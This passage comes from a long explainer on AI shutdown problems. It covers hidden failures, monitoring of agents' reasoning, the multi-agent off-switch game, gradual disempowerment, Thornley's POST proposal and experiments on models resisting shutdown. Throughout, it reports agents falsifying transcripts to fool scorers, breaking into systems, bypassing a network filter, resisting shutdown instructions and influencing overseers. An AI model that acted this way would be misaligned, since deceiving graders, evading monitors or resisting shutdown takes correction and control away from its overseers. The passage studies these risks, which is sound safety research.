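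Hidden failures of this kind have a place in the broader debate about AI risk. The diagram that the MTAIR project built on includes a hypothesis called "inconspicuous failure", which holds that a catastrophic AI failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. It gives these reasons why that might be true of advanced, goal-directed systems:

- Whatever safeguards people add, the system may find the closest harmful strategy that they don't block.
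- The system may have an incentive to deceive people until it is ready for a treacherous turn.
- Training may not prepare the system for situations unlike those it has met before.

An agent that deceives people to prepare for a treacherous turn is already resisting, so that reason doesn't apply to a non-resisting agent, but the others do. For example, the production agent might behave well in every trial and go wrong only when its plants cover a continent, because no trial was that large.

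The attack on Hugging Face offers only limited support for the hypothesis. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June, and by 27 June they had traced some of it to the right test. They failed more in judging how serious the trouble was than in seeing it. A much more capable agent might leave fewer signs, but people who argue that catastrophe is likely can't assume it would leave none.

### Whether a non-resisting agent is easier to catch

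Since a non-resisting agent doesn't hide its mistakes for fear of being stopped, its records should usually be more trustworthy than a resister's.

However, agents can have other reasons to hide things. The ExploitGym agents put a lot of effort into falsifying their transcripts because they expected the automatic scorer to read them. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found false output in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the cases were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool people. But a record falsified to fool a scorer may also mislead people who rely on it.

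An agent that resists shutdown clumsily might be easier to catch than one that doesn't resist. To protect itself, it has to do things that its task doesn't require, such as copying itself to another computer or interfering with the stop command. Operators can set alarms for these actions, and an alarm would give them a strong reason to stop the agent. The production agent wouldn't set off these alarms. It would keep ordering materials and running its plants, and the harmful part of its work might look much like the rest.

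A highly capable agent that resists shutdown would probably be harder to catch than either, because it could anticipate and avoid the alarms. Removing the motive to resist therefore helps most with the agents people have most reason to fear. How much it helps also depends on whether anyone examines the records the agent leaves unaltered.

The ExploitGym agents wrote openly in their reasoning about their plans to deceive the scorer. OpenAI has since expanded its use of automatic monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

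OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds worrying behaviour. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. In an incident like the one in July, this could cut the time between detection and a pause to about an hour, whereas the agents took about 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. The change also addresses the mistake of 27 June, because staff now need a good reason to let a suspicious agent continue.

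These are OpenAI's own estimates and targets, and it made the estimate after learning what the agents had done. The hour begins only when a monitor detects a problem. If the production agent hasn't identified its new waste as dangerous, its reasoning will contain no plan to poison anyone, so even a monitor that reads every word may find nothing to report.

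## When stopping the agent does not end the harm, or nobody is willing to stop it

Even if the directors learn in time that the production agent is dangerous, shutting it down may not end the danger, because its plants and programs might keep running without it. The directors might also know the agent is dangerous but leave it running because they would lose too much by stopping it. Both can happen even if the agent never resists shutdown.

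### Harm that carries on without the agent

Some of the harm may already be on its way when the agent stops. The solvent plants might release a gas that takes five years to reach the upper atmosphere, where it begins to ruin harvests. If each year they release 12% of the amount that would make the damage irreversible, they will have released the full amount after eight years and four months, but only 40% of it will have arrived. Scientists measuring the upper atmosphere would conclude that people had another five years to act, when it was already too late. Much industrial harm is easier to reverse. For example, a polluted river often begins to recover once the pollution stops.

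Some of what the agent started may also continue without it. The button ends the agent's process, but not the control program it wrote for each plant, its standing orders with suppliers, or the free scheduling software that its customers run on their own computers. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to give such programs a stop function. It would have released the same software even if the button had stopped all of it, so this isn't active resistance. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026, when agents regained control of one of OpenAI's servers using material left over from earlier agents' activity.

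Other companies may be running copies of the same flawed agent. If there are 1,000 copies and people have a 99.9% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is only about 37%. Missing one copy matters little if each pollutes only its own river, since stopping the other 999 prevents almost all the harm, but it matters a great deal if any one copy could release a microbe that destroys the world's crops.

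After the shutdown, the directors will still want solvent. If they buy a replacement from the same developer, trained in the same way, it will probably have the same goal. Suppose each agent runs for a year before the directors stop it, and they take a month to install the next. A process that needs ten years of production to become irreversible would then be delayed by only nine months. Stopping an agent helps much more if people use the time to find out what was wrong with it.

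### What a complete shutdown would cover

In Carey and Everitt's model, an agent has shut down only when all its subagents have stopped too. For a system made of many agents, even that isn't enough. A complete shutdown would have to:

- halt every copy that shares the fault, including those that other companies run
- halt the subagents and everything they have started
- cancel the passwords, payments and standing orders that let other people or programs continue the work
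- leave physical processes in a state that is safe without supervision
- prevent anyone from starting a replacement until someone has corrected the fault.

People can do this only if they know what the agent has started, and the production agent won't provide a list unless asked. The directors could instead give it accounts and permissions that expire unless a person renews them. Programs that relied on those permissions would then stop even if nobody remembered them. Expiring permissions wouldn't stop software on customers' computers or remove gas already in the air.

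Other companies' copies also make Carey and Everitt's proof less reassuring. It guarantees that people do at least as well as if they had always stopped the agent, but if a rival's copies would ruin the harvests anyway, people could meet that standard and still lose the harvests. The agent then fails the condition of caution, which requires the outcome of stopping it to be acceptable, even though it did nothing to make that outcome worse.

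A broader shutdown is also more expensive, so people may be less willing to order it. Halting one agent might cost the solvent company a day's production, whereas halting every copy might close a thousand factories.

### Agents that wait for approval alone but not together

Developers might try to avoid these problems by building agents that wait for a person's approval before acting. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would wait when alone may not wait when other agents are involved.

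They build on the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A single agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. Suppose the agent thinks its action is equally likely to gain 10 points or lose 6. Acting immediately is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person allows the action only when it is good.

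People make mistakes, so Agrawal and colleagues use a number *β* that is larger for a less reliable person. They suppose that the agent's beliefs about the value of its action follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. The agent then prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when:

*|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β*

An agent that is confident about its action, or doubts the person's judgement, therefore has less reason to wait.

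To show what happens with two agents, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. The payoffs below list system A first, then system B.

| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is switched off, A does best by waiting, so A would defer to people if it were alone. If both systems wait, their governments can coordinate and both do well. But if A expects B to act, A prefers to act too, because acting gets it 3 points and waiting gets it only 2. Both systems acting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

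The example shows that the systems could stop deferring, but not that they probably would. There is also an equilibrium in which both wait, and it is better for both countries. If A thinks B will act with probability *p* and otherwise wait, acting is worth *4 − p* and waiting is worth *6 − 4p*. A therefore acts only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to act. Rival governments might well be that suspicious of each other in a crisis, but agents run by the same company would have less reason to be.

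Agrawal and colleagues then analyse a general version, in which the agents and the person share the same payoffs but the agents are unsure what they are. If the combined value of actions is the sum of their separate values, agents that would wait alone also wait together, however many there are. If the combined value differs even slightly from that sum, they may no longer wait. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 points will wait, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If there is a bonus of 0.15 when both agents act, an agent that expects the other to act will expect its own action to be worth 0.55, so it no longer waits.

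Whether these agents are resisting shutdown depends on why they don't wait. In the cable crisis, delay gives the other country an advantage. If that is A's only reason not to wait, it would act immediately even if it knew its government would approve, so it isn't resisting. In the general version, delay does no harm. If the person were certain to approve, waiting and acting would be equally good, and the agent would wait, because agents in this model wait when they are indifferent. An agent that acts without waiting in this version does so only because the person might wrongly switch it off, so it is actively resisting shutdown even though it never touches the switch.

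We can therefore conclude little about non-resisting agents from the general theorem, but the cable crisis shows how such agents could leave people less time to stop them. Agrawal and colleagues leave open how the problem changes with more than two agents. The agents in their model also choose simultaneously and can't communicate, while real ones might be able to reassure or mislead each other.

### Why people might leave a harmful system running

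People can lose the ability to stop a system even if it does nothing to prevent them. Suppose the production agent's faults are expected to do the country 10 points of harm in its first year, and stopping it would do 5. The expected harm from leaving it running rises by 5 points each year. The harm from stopping it rises by 10, because hospitals and farms come to rely on its products and the engineers who could run the plants retire. Stopping is worthwhile in the first year and breaks even in the second. From the third year on, people do better to leave the agent running, although they would have done better still to stop it at the beginning. They could get out of this position by training new engineers and winding the agent down slowly, but only if they started before the agent's harm became irreversible.

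In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if people delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He thought people would eventually be unable to reverse the change, partly because they would have no other options and partly because the system could stop them. Even if the system didn't resist, the lack of other options would remain.

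Competition can also make people reluctant to stop an agent. Suppose ten companies each run a production agent and gain 5 points from it. Each agent does 8 points of damage, which the ten companies share equally. If they all run their agents, each company loses 3 points overall, so all would prefer that everyone stopped. But a company that stops alone gives up 5 points and avoids only 0.8 points of damage. None of them stops unless they can make an agreement and check that the others keep it, or a government forces them all to stop.

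This trap is weaker when the danger is obvious and extreme, because directors who were sure that their own agent would kill everyone would have no profit to protect. It is strongest when the danger is uncertain or each company adds only a little to it. If each agent adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and only one company stops its agent, that company reduces the total risk from 10% to 9% and may go out of business.

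Finally, the harm may grow so slowly that there never seems to be a particular day to act. Suppose a government would intervene if living conditions worsened by 5% in a year, but they worsen by 3% each year. After 23 years, conditions are less than half as good, and the government has never had to decide whether to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event. People can guard against this by comparing conditions with those of 20 years ago as well as last year's, provided they still trust the measurements.

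### How people could lose control gradually

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how the measurements themselves could go wrong. Some goals are easier to measure than others. A developer can train an AI to persuade someone to vote for a candidate by trying many approaches and keeping whatever works, but it is much harder to train an AI by trial and error to help that person decide whether the candidate deserves their vote. Machine learning therefore makes people better at pursuing measurable substitutes for what they want. In his scenario, companies pursue profit by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them.

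For a while, people notice these failures and improve the measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they need AI to make the corrections too, and those corrections also aim at something measurable. Christiano thinks there might never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people would be getting richer for a while. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Eventually people would lose any real influence over society's direction. If that loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The second part of his post mostly concerns agents that resist, since it is about systems that seek influence and may defend themselves against shutdown.

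The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a more concrete story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software to assist their managers, and the software soon replaces the managers. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that can run without people. Each company roughly aims to maximise production. The companies sell people so many cheap goods that it is hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time people are certain that the companies endanger them, people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

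In one version of the story, people ask their governments to shut the production web down. The governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, "so no shutdown occurs". Critch also describes the companies' facilities as "well-defended", which might include active resistance. But the people who depend on the machines might prevent a shutdown even if the machines did not resist it.

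Critch argues more broadly that stopping one company would change little, because competition would push others into the same role. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person rejoins them. He therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as improving individual agents.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. The paper does not assume that any agent has a misaligned goal. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and enforced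 the law, institutions would have less reason to look after people. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens.

A government might not correct what went wrong in the economy. If it supported citizens whose jobs AI had taken, they would depend on its payments and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could weaken citizens' influence over the government too. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say over their future. In the worst outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs. Either outcome could happen even if every agent obeyed its operator and stopped on command.

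### Whether people would let this happen

People may fight back long before they lose control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering feedback that worsens the risks but not feedback that would limit them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and US screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also doubts that the loss of influence would be worldwide, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and are likely to adopt AI at different speeds.

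This is a good reason to doubt that people would drift into catastrophe, but protesters don't always win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects that people whose income depends on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it. Christiano and Critch both allow for protest. Christiano expects pushes for reform that are mostly badly directed, and the people in Critch's story ask for a shutdown that their governments can't deliver.

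Another critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The critic argues that people may be able to deal with the problems as they emerge. This applies to an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, because it leaves people free to respond at any stage, as long as they still can and want to. The critic also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, but this doesn't apply to the non-resisting agent, because its goal is misaligned.

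Replying to criticism in a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* says that even if everyone had an AI representative that served them faithfully, those representatives might not solve collective action problems. Countries in an arms race might send brilliant AI diplomats who still failed to reach a settlement because each was trying to commit to its demands before the others did. The researcher isn't certain, and thinks the answer depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

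A separate difficulty with Critch's story is that its companies end up destroying their own shareholders. A manager that really served those shareholders would warn them and try to negotiate a way out with rival companies. The story works only if the managers are misaligned, as the production agent would be, or if the boards are so afraid of falling behind that they have told their managers to stop consulting them.

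The cost of looking after people also matters. If keeping everyone fed took a tiny share of a company's output, the company would hardly fall behind its rivals by doing it. But small costs might matter more early in a race, when a slight lead could decide who grows fastest. None of these accounts measures that cost, so they show that competition could prevent a shutdown, but not that it probably would.

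### Agents that change what people want

People's willingness to stop an agent also depends on what they value, and the agent's ordinary work might change those values. The production agent could run advertisements that teach a generation to prefer cheap disposable goods to clean rivers, because this sells more solvent. It would run the same advertisements if nobody could shut it down, so it isn't resisting shutdown. But voters who would once have demanded a shutdown might now sincerely oppose one, even knowing all the relevant facts.

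It is hard to say when such a change counts as harm, because people may have lost something important by their earlier values but not by their new ones. Culture has always changed what people want, and few would call every such change a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI might make these changes more dangerous. Ideas that badly damaged the communities holding them used to die out with those communities. If AI systems could keep such an idea alive and spread it, it might do much more damage before it disappeared.

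AI can already be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

However, giving money once is very different from changing what one cares about for years. The result also shows how well AI persuades people when that is its task, not how often it changes their values as a by-product of other work. People who feel pressured may hold their views more firmly, an effect Jedlička discusses as a source of resistance to AI. They might also hear equally persuasive AI systems arguing the other side. The production agent's campaign would be most dangerous if everyone who could afford such systems profited from selling solvent.

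### The pauses of 2026

Developers do sometimes stop valuable work. After the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and testing. The details below come from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

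| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | All other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | From late September, with no end date |

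Each company made these decisions itself. According to the Press Trust of India, the September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused the other work. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

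These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI was willing to delay its most important models while its rivals could keep working. But most of the pauses lasted only weeks, and because Anthropic was also pausing some of its work, OpenAI may have fallen behind less than if it had stopped alone. The pauses also aren't evidence of whether a government would order a shutdown if companies refused to stop.

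The paused work was mainly training and testing, and stopping it didn't leave anyone without electricity or food. The companies were also responding to specific incidents, such as an attack on a named company or an agent getting past a filter. If the production agent made life 3% worse each year while supplying half the country's hospitals, its directors would have much more to lose by stopping it, and they would have no such incident to prompt them to act.

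## Whether a capable agent would remain non-resisting

If highly capable agents with wrong goals always resist shutdown, the production agent is only a thought experiment. But if engineers can train an agent not to resist shutdown without first getting its goal right, people may end up running agents much like the production agent.

### Why a preference about the outcome leads to resistance

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to control whether their shutdown buttons are pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Suppose the production agent expects 100 points from carrying on and 20 from shutting down.

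| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Works against a press | 10% | 92 |
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 60 |
| Works towards a press | 90% | 28 |

The agent tries to keep the shutdown button from being pressed, and would give up almost 32 points to do so. If it expected more points from shutting down than from continuing, it would try to get the button pressed instead.

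Thornley's proof doesn't need numerical scores. It needs only an agent that prefers what it expects after a press to what it expects without one, or the reverse, and that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
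- It doesn't care about shifting probability between outcomes that it likes equally.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference between the two outcomes. Utility indifference removes the preference by compensating the agent for shutdown, and Thornley has since proposed a different solution.

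### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a run of the agent from its start to its shutdown. A POST agent can prefer one twelve-month run to another, but has no preference between any twelve-month run and any one-month run.

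Suppose a one-month run makes 10 tonnes of solvent and a twelve-month run makes 100. An agent that was merely indifferent between them would prefer the twelve-month run if it made 101 tonnes instead. A POST agent would still have no preference between the two runs, even though it prefers a twelve-month run that makes 101 tonnes to one that makes 100. Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked are called incomplete. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that the main theorems predicting interference with shutdown all assume complete preferences.

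In this proposal, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent that could pick the length of its run would therefore pick at random, then do as well as it could in the time it had.

Most agents can't pick a length outright and can only change the odds. For these cases, Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. For each option, the agent adds up how well it would do at each possible length *l*, and ignores how likely each length is. It chooses X over Y if:

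*Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)*

Suppose the production agent's ordinary work earns 10 points if the directors stop it after a month and 100 if they stop it after a year, and the two are equally likely. Lobbying the directors would lose it 2 points either way but raise the chance of the longer run to 90%. An agent that maximised its average score would lobby, because it would average 89 points by lobbying and 55 by ordinary work. A neutral agent would leave the directors alone, because its scores add up to 110 for ordinary work (10 + 100) and 106 for lobbying (8 + 98). Cullen and colleagues compare this to how you might act if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment.

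### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues, who include Thornley, tested a training method for POST in gridworlds, which are small boards where an agent moves between squares to collect coins before it is shut down. Each board has a button that delays the shutdown. They trained the agents on 976 boards and then tested them on 200 boards with new designs.

During training, an agent plays the same board 32 times without remembering its earlier runs. When it collects a coin on run number *i*, its reward is:

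*reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m*

Here *c* is the value of the coin, *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. The constant *λ* was 0.9 in the gridworlds. Longer runs offer more coins, and dividing by *m* removes that advantage.

The first part of the formula discourages repetition. Suppose there are two possible lengths and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third run, choosing the long one again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the short one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random.

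Cullen and colleagues compared these agents with ones that received the plain value of each coin, using two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the length of its run. "Neutrality" measures how random its choice of length was. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

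| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness on test boards | Neutrality on test boards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, POST reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, POST reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A neutrality of about 0.76 corresponds to choosing one of two lengths 78% of the time. The researchers were surprised that the POST agents were also more useful on new boards, and suspect that choosing at random kept these agents from learning the training boards too closely.

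The method also worked on language models. A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written multiple-choice problems. It then tested them on 500 problems of a new kind, in which a model could accept a worse result at every run length for a better chance of a long run. Training cut the average probability of making this trade from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, the trade was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the problems. After training, it was the most likely choice on under 1% of problems for Qwen and none for Llama.

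A 30% chance of delaying shutdown would still be far too high in a dangerous agent. Given ten independent opportunities, the agent would delay its shutdown at least once 97% of the time. In an earlier experiment, training a smaller Llama model reduced how often it chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%. The tests are also very simple, and the researchers want to try the method on agents that do realistic computer work.

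Thornley has suggested that neutrality may be easier to train than a good goal. Developers can easily see how long a run lasted, so they can reward the right behaviour accurately, and neutrality is a simple rule, which may carry over better to new situations. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet tested this, and acknowledge that neutrality might be just as hard to train. But if Thornley is right, developers could realistically end up with agents that have a misaligned goal but no motive to resist. POST is meant as a failsafe for such agents.

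### What a neutral agent may still do before it stops

POST doesn't change the agent's preferences between runs of the same length. If the production agent prefers a year of high output and poisoned water to a year of lower output and clean water, it will still poison the water. POST also doesn't require it to report a broken sensor.

The agent may delay its own shutdown, as long as it gives up nothing to do so. In one test on LessWrong, influencing shutdown also improved the result however long the agent ran, and the trained Qwen model favoured influencing it. A neutral production agent could likewise take over the company's payroll to speed up its work, even though this would make the directors less willing to stop it.

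POST also doesn't rule out subagents. In the discussion on LessWrong, a commenter who defends the proposal concedes that a neutral agent would create them if they helped at every possible length. The commenter argues that an exact copy of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that building a capable agent that wasn't neutral would probably require a separate training process. The commenter adds that people would probably notice the subagents, because a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources hiding them to avoid shutdown. These points are more reassuring about subagents as sophisticated as the agent itself than about a simple control program that keeps a solvent plant running, which needs no training and can do harm without being hidden.

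### Thorstad's case that resistance is less likely than it looks

Thornley's proposal would be less necessary if capable agents didn't usually resist shutdown in the first place. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that they would in the cases that matter. He defines the "catastrophic shutdown problem" as designing an agent that does three things:

1. It shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.
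2. It doesn't try to prevent such requests in those circumstances.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An agent that ignores a stop order while sorting files does not fail Thorstad's test. He also drops Thornley's requirement that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown, because he sees nothing clearly wrong with an agent encouraging people to stop it before it causes a catastrophe. He sets aside the other criteria of corrigibility, so an agent could pass his test and still deceive people about its work or leave their safety equipment broken.

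Thorstad thinks the argument from instrumental convergence needs a further assumption, because survival might serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. Its defenders would have to assume that agents place no value on human welfare for its own sake, or that their other goals often outweigh it even when a catastrophe is at stake. Thorstad thinks this assumption needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from the usefulness of survival. Some defenders, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, do argue for something close to it.

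#### Preferences that change when someone asks

Thorstad answers Thornley's first theorem with a story about his dog. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may generally prefer to carry on but prefer to stop when asked.

A shutdown request could change the agent's choice by giving it evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, especially if people explain how worried they are. It could also change the choice if the agent cares about respecting people's wishes. The agent then wouldn't be indifferent between obeying a request and tampering with the button after receiving one, which would violate the last of Thornley's six conditions.

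The first reply works only if the agent rates the disaster as bad. Carey's faulty machine, which gave the disaster a high score, ignored the stop order. Thorstad accepts that an agent largely unconcerned with human preferences would be a problem, but thinks Thornley hasn't shown that such agents are likely. Thornley argues that it would be hard to make an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes fails to do so is very different from one that causes an existential catastrophe after people have emphatically warned it not to.

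An agent that would obey any request it received could still try to prevent the request from being made, just as a dog that always drops things on command may learn to take them behind the shed, where nobody will see. Preventing the request is the second part of Thorstad's problem. Caring about people's wishes would probably discourage it too, but only if the agent cared about what they would have asked for as well as what they did ask for.

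#### What an agent learns from training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) presents a theorem about an agent in a situation unlike its training, where it can shut down or go to other states, including one it can visit repeatedly.

Suppose the agent's learned goal gives 10 points for shutting down and 1 point for each visit to another state. After discounting later visits, repeated visits are worth 5 points in total, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1 point and repeated visits worth 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. If the agent cares enough about the future, this swap turns any goal that leads it to shut down into one that doesn't. With nine states to revisit, there are at least nine goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown for every one that leads it to shut down. If training makes all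 of these goals equally likely, the agent shuts down at most one time in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all of an agent's possible actions in a new situation are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away, but having several bad options doesn't make them likely to choose one. They have learned in other situations that stealing is wrong. Modern AI systems also learn general ideas from training and apply them to new cases, so an agent that has learned to respect shutdown requests in some situations will probably respect them in similar ones.

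This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it leaves open what agents learn about shutdown. Thorstad agrees that current training may include too few shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that adding more would improve safety. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can infer little about what an agent will do with the values it has from what it would do under most rearrangements of them. The paper also objects that Turner and colleagues argue that agents would avoid shutdown, when the claim at issue is that they would pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe.

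#### Which agents these objections make more likely

Thorstad's reasons for expecting less resistance mostly depend on agents caring about people or their wishes. An agent that doesn't resist shutdown because it doesn't want to cause a catastrophe also has a reason to avoid starting one. Its goal would be much less likely to lead to catastrophe, though it might still cause one by accident, for example by releasing waste that it wrongly believed was safe.

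His objections therefore do more to lower the estimated danger from AI in general than to raise the estimated chance of an agent like the production agent, which has a ruinous goal but does not resist shutdown. That combination requires a cause of non-resistance that works regardless of the goal, which POST is meant to provide.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their work. In his example, a gridworld run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button to gain three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. There is no limit to how many points the neutral agent can lose this way. If the short run offered 2 points and the long run 1,000, the ordinary agent would always collect 1,000 and the neutral agent would average 501.

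He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they would rather have kept the money. This person mistakenly ignores that paying the tax affects whether they go to jail. A neutral agent similarly ignores that pressing the button would give it time to do more.

Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, because it judges an agent only against what was possible in the length it chose. But Thornley argues that agents that follow Neutrality+ can be useful in the ordinary sense too, because they would work much like agents that maximise their average score and take the odds of shutdown as given. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

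Some of the loss is also intended. When the neutral production agent decides not to lobby its directors, it scores an average of 55 instead of 89, but the directors would be glad that it gave up those points. The loss is more serious when people want the agent to keep running. If its developers count a power failure as a kind of shutdown, the agent won't pay for a backup generator whose only benefit is to keep it running, so someone else must remember to buy one. A company might accept that inconvenience if it believed that its agent would otherwise resist shutdown, but Thorstad's argument gives it some reason to doubt that the agent would.

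### How models respond to shutdown requests

The best-known experiment on shutdown resistance used models from 2025 and earlier. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

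According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if its task was unfinished reduced its rate to 67%, and the rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

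But Schlatter and colleagues also report that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier account of the experiments, reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but often didn't eliminate it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected the models were confused about which instruction to follow. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, though a model that valued its own survival should have resisted. They don't claim their instructions would work everywhere, and they think resistance could return in a modified version of the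 test.

A model that avoids shutdown only to finish its maths problems is still resisting, like Russell's coffee robot, which resists so that it can fetch the coffee. The robot would have that reason to resist however clearly people explained what they wanted. But the models in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests stopped resisting once the instructions were clear, so they did not seem to prioritise finishing the task over following instructions.

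#### Results from 2026

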